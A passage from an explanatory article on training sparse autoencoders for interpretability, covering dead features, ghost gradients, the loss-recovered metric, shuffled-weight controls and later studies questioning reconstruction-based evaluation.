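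This would explain why the encoder vectors are so similar, even across seeds, because the inputs that can serve as a bias depend on the transformer and its data, not on the autoencoder's starting weights. Nothing comparable would make the decoder columns similar. The group reported confirming some implications of this account on larger models. It concluded that the pre-encoder bias explained why the neurons were similar but not why they failed, and attributed the failure to the L1 penalty killing features before they learned a useful direction.

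If so, neurons in the cluster should fire less often as training continues. Bricken and colleagues found that more of them stopped firing when training ran longer. But the February explanation doesn't account for Nanda's run, in which they started to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens, and by 2 billion most had densities between about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

### Ghost gradients

By January 2024, Anthropic's group had a replacement for resampling called ghost gradients, or "ghost grads", which gives dead neurons a gradient throughout training instead of resetting them four times. The group had found that the share of dead neurons grew with the size of the autoencoder, and could easily pass 50% in very large ones even with resampling.

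The method computes the residual as usual, then runs the autoencoder again using only the dead neurons (here, those that haven't fired for 2 million tokens), with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. Unlike the ReLU, the exponential has a positive output and slope even for negative inputs, so every dead neuron gets a gradient. The method scales the dead neurons' combined output to half the length of the residual and measures the squared error between the two. It then scales this error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss. Because the dead neurons' output starts out shorter than the residual, the gradient tends to raise their inputs until they fire again.

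Autoencoders trained with ghost gradients had very few dead neurons and often none. With the same number of living neurons, they performed at least as well as autoencoders trained with resampling. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation, but this could still be less than the computation needed to train a larger autoencoder with half its neurons dead.

Later results for ghost gradients were less encouraging. In its February update, the group reported a bug that had marked every neuron as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse. The group still saw a big improvement on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling, but became competitive when the team multiplied the extra loss by the share of neurons that were dead. Without that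 factor, the extra loss is as large as the reconstruction loss even when only a few neurons are dead. The team kept resampling as its default.

In March, Anthropic's group reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to training, several of its earlier improvements no longer helped meaningfully, and it revised its view of ghost gradients. In April, it published the full recipe, which used neither ghost gradients nor resampling. Anthropic reported that less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training and that adding either method didn't lower the loss. A feature also counted as dead sooner than in 2023, after 10 million inactive samples instead of about 102 million.

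The group didn't isolate which change kept the neurons alive. The gradual increase of λ early in training is a plausible explanation. With the 2023 method, very wide autoencoders often had many dead or nearly identical features.

### Dead features in later autoencoders

Features in a TopK autoencoder die if they never rank among the k largest. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. It trains the dead features to reconstruct the residual. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of search in medical texts, this loss cut the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38, out of 9,216. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that without the loss, between 61% and 83% of features died in autoencoders trained on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. Almost none died with it, though those autoencoders were also four times as wide.

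The auxiliary loss doesn't always work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that two newer variants of TopK still had many dead features when L0 was low. These features fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in the window used to count dead features, much like those in the ultralow-density cluster of 2023.

Far more features can die outside language models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on many models. Almost no features were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Most of the dead features were already dead when training began.

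The cause was the average activation vector, **μ**. At the start, when the biases are zero, a feature with encoder vector **w** receives the input **w**·**μ** + **w**·(**x** − **μ**). The first term is the same for every token, and if it is negative and large enough, no token can make the feature fire. Simon and colleagues measured the relative size of **μ** by γ, its length divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They predicted that the ReLU alone would leave a share Φ(−C/γ) of features dead at the start, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 vectors. This gives about one feature in 100,000 at γ = 1, and 39% at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Competition for the top k places leaves more features dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share of features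 dead from the ReLU, and 0.89 with the share dead once competition was included.

The auxiliary loss also applies the ReLU, so it can't revive a feature whose input is always negative. Such a feature recovers only as the decoder bias learns the average of the data, which takes very long when γ is high. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. The remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the data. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, ordinary training left about 75% of features dead and the auxiliary loss left 25%, but starting the bias at the centre left almost none.

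For most models, Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as that starting point, which the Anthropic group had used in 2023. Their results give a clearer reason for it than the toy problems that first led the group to add the bias. It made little difference on language models with a low γ, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which may explain why Anthropic could later drop it.

Centring the data doesn't help if the activations vary in only a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four directions out of 4,096 contain 99% of the variance, and about 58% of features were still dead after training with a centred bias. Rescaling the data so that it varied equally in every direction prevented these deaths.

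Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder form of the problem in language models. The outputs of attention layers effectively use only about 60% of their dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and autoencoders trained on them have more dead features. Wang and colleagues initialised the feature directions in the part of the space where the data varies most, and replaced Adam with SparseAdam, a version designed for gradients that are mostly zero. In autoencoders with a million features on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%. Bricken and colleagues had suggested trying sparse optimisers to deal with stale momentum in their 2023 paper on image networks.

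## How runs were judged and which training advice held up

Loss on new data, which usually shows whether a change to training has helped, was a poor guide for the autoencoders. It measures reconstruction error and the size of the activations, while Bricken and colleagues wanted features that people could understand. An autoencoder with 512 neurons could copy the transformer's 512 neurons. Activation vectors have no negative entries, so they would pass through the ReLU unchanged and be reconstructed perfectly, but each feature would be as polysemantic as the neuron it copied. Requiring sparsity doesn't rule out useless solutions either. As Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* (2025), an autoencoder of unlimited width could have a separate feature for every possible vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but the features wouldn't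 explain anything.

The loss also depends on λ, so losses from runs with different λ are not comparable. In April 2024, Anthropic held λ fixed and used the loss to work out how best to divide a given amount of computation between more features and more training steps. But the group still chose λ by looking at which features were most useful, and warned that a lower loss might no longer mean better features at large enough scales.

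Bricken's team first looked for a single measure to replace the loss. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, on the theory that the best set of features gives the shortest description. The "bounce" on artificial data appeared in this measure. On the real transformer the measure failed, because it generally didn't correlate with how interpretable or how sparse the features were. A run with hundreds of active features per token could score better than a sparser one if its reconstruction error was low, presumably because whatever the features leave out also takes information to describe.

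The team judged runs by combining several imperfect signals. They inspected features by hand, looked at feature density histograms, and checked the reconstruction error and L0. They also tested methods on toy models, where they knew the true features and could check whether the autoencoder had found them. They describe these models as crucial to their early progress.

The team trusted human judgement most, but it was slow and first impressions could be wrong. The third base64 feature in A/1, for example, seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings it fired on. For a more formal test, co-author Adam Jermyn scored features and neurons blind on a 14-point scale. It covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effects on the output. He looked at examples across the full range of activation strengths,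 because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. However, he could score only 162 features and neurons in total, so the method was no use for comparing dozens of training runs.

### Loss recovered

The most widely copied measure from the paper is loss recovered, which tests whether the transformer still works when the autoencoder's output replaces its MLP activations. Let M be the transformer's normal loss, R its loss with the reconstructed activations, and Z its loss when all the MLP activations are set to zero. Then

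loss recovered = (Z − R) / (Z − M)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0%. Suppose the transformer's normal loss is 3.5, its loss without the MLP is 4.0, and its loss with the autoencoder is 3.605. The MLP layer lowers the loss by 0.5, and the reconstruction preserves 0.395 of this, or 79%.

Bricken and colleagues report that A/1 recovered 79% of the loss. The largest run, A/5, with 131,072 features and λ = 0.004, recovered 94.5%. Both runs used the same λ, so the improvement came from width. Having 32 times as many features cut the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%. The researchers expected this pattern because they think there is a long tail of features, so each further gain in loss recovered takes more features than the last. For the same reason, recovering 79% of the loss doesn't mean finding 79% of the features.

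They also thought the percentages were overestimates, because a transformer with its MLP layer removed may be an especially bad baseline. In the example above, suppose that replacing every activation vector with the average vector gave a loss of 3.8. Measured from that baseline, the same autoencoder would recover only 0.195 out of 0.3, or 65%. The team also mentions informal experiments, with unpublished data, in which transformers trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages, so a high score is possible with much less than the full layer.

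The baseline is even weaker in the residual stream, where setting the activations to zero removes everything the model has computed so far. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, reports that an autoencoder with 16 million features scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure. But with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 had the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of its computing budget. This problem is less serious for the one-layer model, because removing its MLP leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

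Loss recovered means little without L0, since an autoencoder can usually reconstruct more by using more features. Bricken's team therefore plotted the two together and drew a line for each λ connecting autoencoders of different widths. Lowering λ raises both L0 and loss recovered, so one run is clearly better than another only if it recovers more of the loss without using more active features, or recovers as much while using fewer.

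### The control with shuffled weights

An autoencoder could also score well by finding patterns in the text that the transformer merely passes along. To test for this, the team randomly shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the individual weights but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

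Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them.

"Towards Monosemanticity" used automated interpretability to compare the shuffled model's features with those of A/1. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new text. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. The shuffled model's features had the higher median score. More of them always fired on one token, and such features are easy to explain and predict. Among the remaining features, those of A/1 scored higher, while those of the shuffled model scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

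Two other tests favoured the trained model. In one, Claude used a feature's explanation to judge which next tokens the feature should make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for A/1, 53% for neurons and 50%, the level of chance, for the shuffled model. The other was human scoring. Neither result is surprising, since a model with shuffled weights has no sensible outputs for its features to affect, and effects on the output counted for up to 3 of the 14 points in the human score. The comparison with the shuffled model supports the claim that A/1 reflects something the transformer learned, but it also shows that a high automated score is weak evidence of this.

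Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a retitled version of the study of untrained transformers mentioned earlier. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In many settings, the randomised models got automated scores similar to those of the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed even the information about the token's identity. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

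Heap and colleagues say that automated scores separated the two models in the Anthropic control. This fits the scores for effects on the output, but not those for activations, where the shuffled model had the higher median. They also measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models. In random models, the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, which agrees with the Anthropic paper. They conclude that average scores can't show whether autoencoders learn anything from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

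### Data and learning rate

These measures are the evidence for the other training advice in "Towards Monosemanticity", including to use more data without repeats. The researchers also compared several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and varied the number of steps. Lower rates gave a lower total loss and more "real" features, judging by the density histograms, as long as training had enough steps. Gradually reducing the rate during training did not improve results further. As with the changes to the architecture, the team published no rigorous comparisons.

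Anthropic's April 2024 recipe fits the advice about low learning rates. Its default rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the 10⁻³ that Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the gated-autoencoder paper, gives for the 2023 runs. But the group changed its approach to reducing the rate, and the new recipe lowers it steadily to zero over the last fifth of training.

The evidence on whether more training data helps is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues tested autoencoders with about 16,000 features at several points in training, and on many of their measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million of 500 million tokens. They warn that small numerical gains can hide large differences in quality, and that wider autoencoders may need more training. Their tests also use common concepts, such as professions and languages, so the tests could easily miss improvements in rare features, which should benefit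 most from more data.

### Conmy's tests

Conmy tested parts of the recipe himself in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. He used the same public one-layer GELU model as Neel Nanda, and judged his runs by L0 and loss recovered. He considered interpretability and usefulness more important, but they were much harder to measure. He ranked five parts of the recipe, starting with the most important:

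1. **Width.** Wide autoencoders were crucial for recovering much of the loss with few active features. Conmy was wary of interpreting a model with only about 79% of the loss recovered, as in A/1, and wanted more than 90%, because the baseline is so weak.
2. **Resampling.** Loss recovered rose sharply at the resampling steps in almost all runs, while L0 jumped and then settled only slightly above its earlier value. In several autoencoders with about 131,000 features, giving dead neurons ordinary random weights instead lowered L0 slightly but loss recovered by a lot.
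3. **Learning-rate warm-up.** This was Conmy's own addition to the Anthropic recipe. At the start of training and after each resampling, he cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back to normal over 1,000 steps. It helped at widths of about 65,000 and 131,000, though less than resampling did.
4. **Learning rate.** Lower rates made neurons less likely to die quickly, but those runs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more of the loss. He used 1.2 × 10⁻³.
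5. **Shuffling.** Conmy normally shuffled activation vectors in a buffer of about 524,000, and expected training to get much worse without this. Instead, his three unshuffled runs seemed better than the runs with all his other best choices.

The last result conflicts with the Anthropic group's advice to mix vectors from different contexts, and Conmy found it very surprising. He checked that his training and test data were separate, and still didn't recommend giving up shuffling. In an early test on another model, he couldn't tell whether shuffling helped or hurt, but the effect didn't seem large. His data were still partly mixed, because the software shuffled the order of the documents. With sequences of 128 tokens, a batch of 4,096 vectors also covers about 32 stretches of text, which may have been varied enough.

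Most of Conmy's runs used about 245 million tokens. He gives Anthropic's figure as 20 billion, but Bricken's team trained on about 8 billion vectors, so his runs were about 3% as long. He reports that L0 and loss recovered had generally levelled off by then, though some runs still improved slightly at later resamplings. His learning-rate result is the least secure because he stopped all those runs very early. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that low rates work better when training has enough steps. The ranking as a whole is stronger evidence than the anecdotes in the original paper, at least for width and resampling, but Conmy presented it as a quick guess and hadn't checked it thoroughly.

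### Anthropic's results in 2024

The April 2024 update gives results for autoencoders with 131,072 features, the same number as A/5. Anthropic trained them for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors, or about 819 million in total, a tenth of the 2023 figure. The table shows the loss recovered, with L0 in brackets:

| Activations | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 98.3% (100) | 96.4% (39) | 91.4% (20) |
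| Four-layer model, MLP | 96.8% (264) | 92.9% (70) | 88.4% (26) |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 95.7% (82) | 90.4% (33) | 83.9% (9) |

At the default λ of 5, the one-layer result is better than A/5's 94.5%, which suggests that a better recipe can make up for having much less data, at least by this measure. But Anthropic had changed the loss, the initialisation, the learning rate and the treatment of dead neurons all at once, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Bricken's team also quoted the 94.5% without giving A/5's L0, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from how many features are active at a time.

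Even with both numbers, L0 can be misleading. Anthropic describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. It therefore mostly compared the loss over a range of λ values, model sizes and layers, and was generally interested in changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% or simplified training without a downside.

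### When better scores mean worse features

More recent experiments tested whether good reconstruction shows that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others. They gave their autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct L0 of 20. All four designs, which didn't include the original L1 design, explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, but the other three found only 7–9%, almost all among the most frequent.

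The same researchers did test that design on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They kept each decoder column's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher, and the autoencoder still explained as much of the variance as one trained freely. With newer designs, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for freely trained ones. The restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, which makes these results less damning. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have 0.6 of its length in a direction it has learned, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

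L0 causes a different problem, which *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated with artificial data. The data had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of only 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with exactly the right features and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. An autoencoder that can't use enough features at once can reduce its error by mixing into each feature's column a little of the other features that tend to occur with it. On a plot of L0 against reconstruction, the wrong dictionary would therefore look better than the right one.

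On the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features were best at detecting labelled concepts when L0 was around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. The figure of 200 comes from larger models and doesn't show what L0 would be right for 512 MLP neurons. There may be no single correct value, since later work on artificial data found that the best L0 for learning the directions of features differs from the best L0 for detecting when they are active, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). One result in the toy model does favour Anthropic's later JumpReLU method, from January 2025, which kept L0 near the correct value over a wide range of penalties.

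Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, and found that a better balance of L0 and loss recovered didn't reliably predict better results on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, had a worse balance than TopK but scored best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. The ReLU design with an L1 penalty recovered the least loss, and other designs beat it on five measures. But at a width of about 65,000 and an L0 above 200, it was the best at detecting a concept with a single feature.

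The newer measures also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the benchmark's measures and found that two should not be used. Both test the effect of removing the features linked to a concept, and when many features were removed, scores got worse the longer an autoencoder had trained. Both were also among the five measures that favoured Matryoshka autoencoders. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets to test how well a few features could detect labelled concepts, but even it did poorly at separating versions of the same design. Reconstruction error distinguished between autoencoders more clearly than any of the six.
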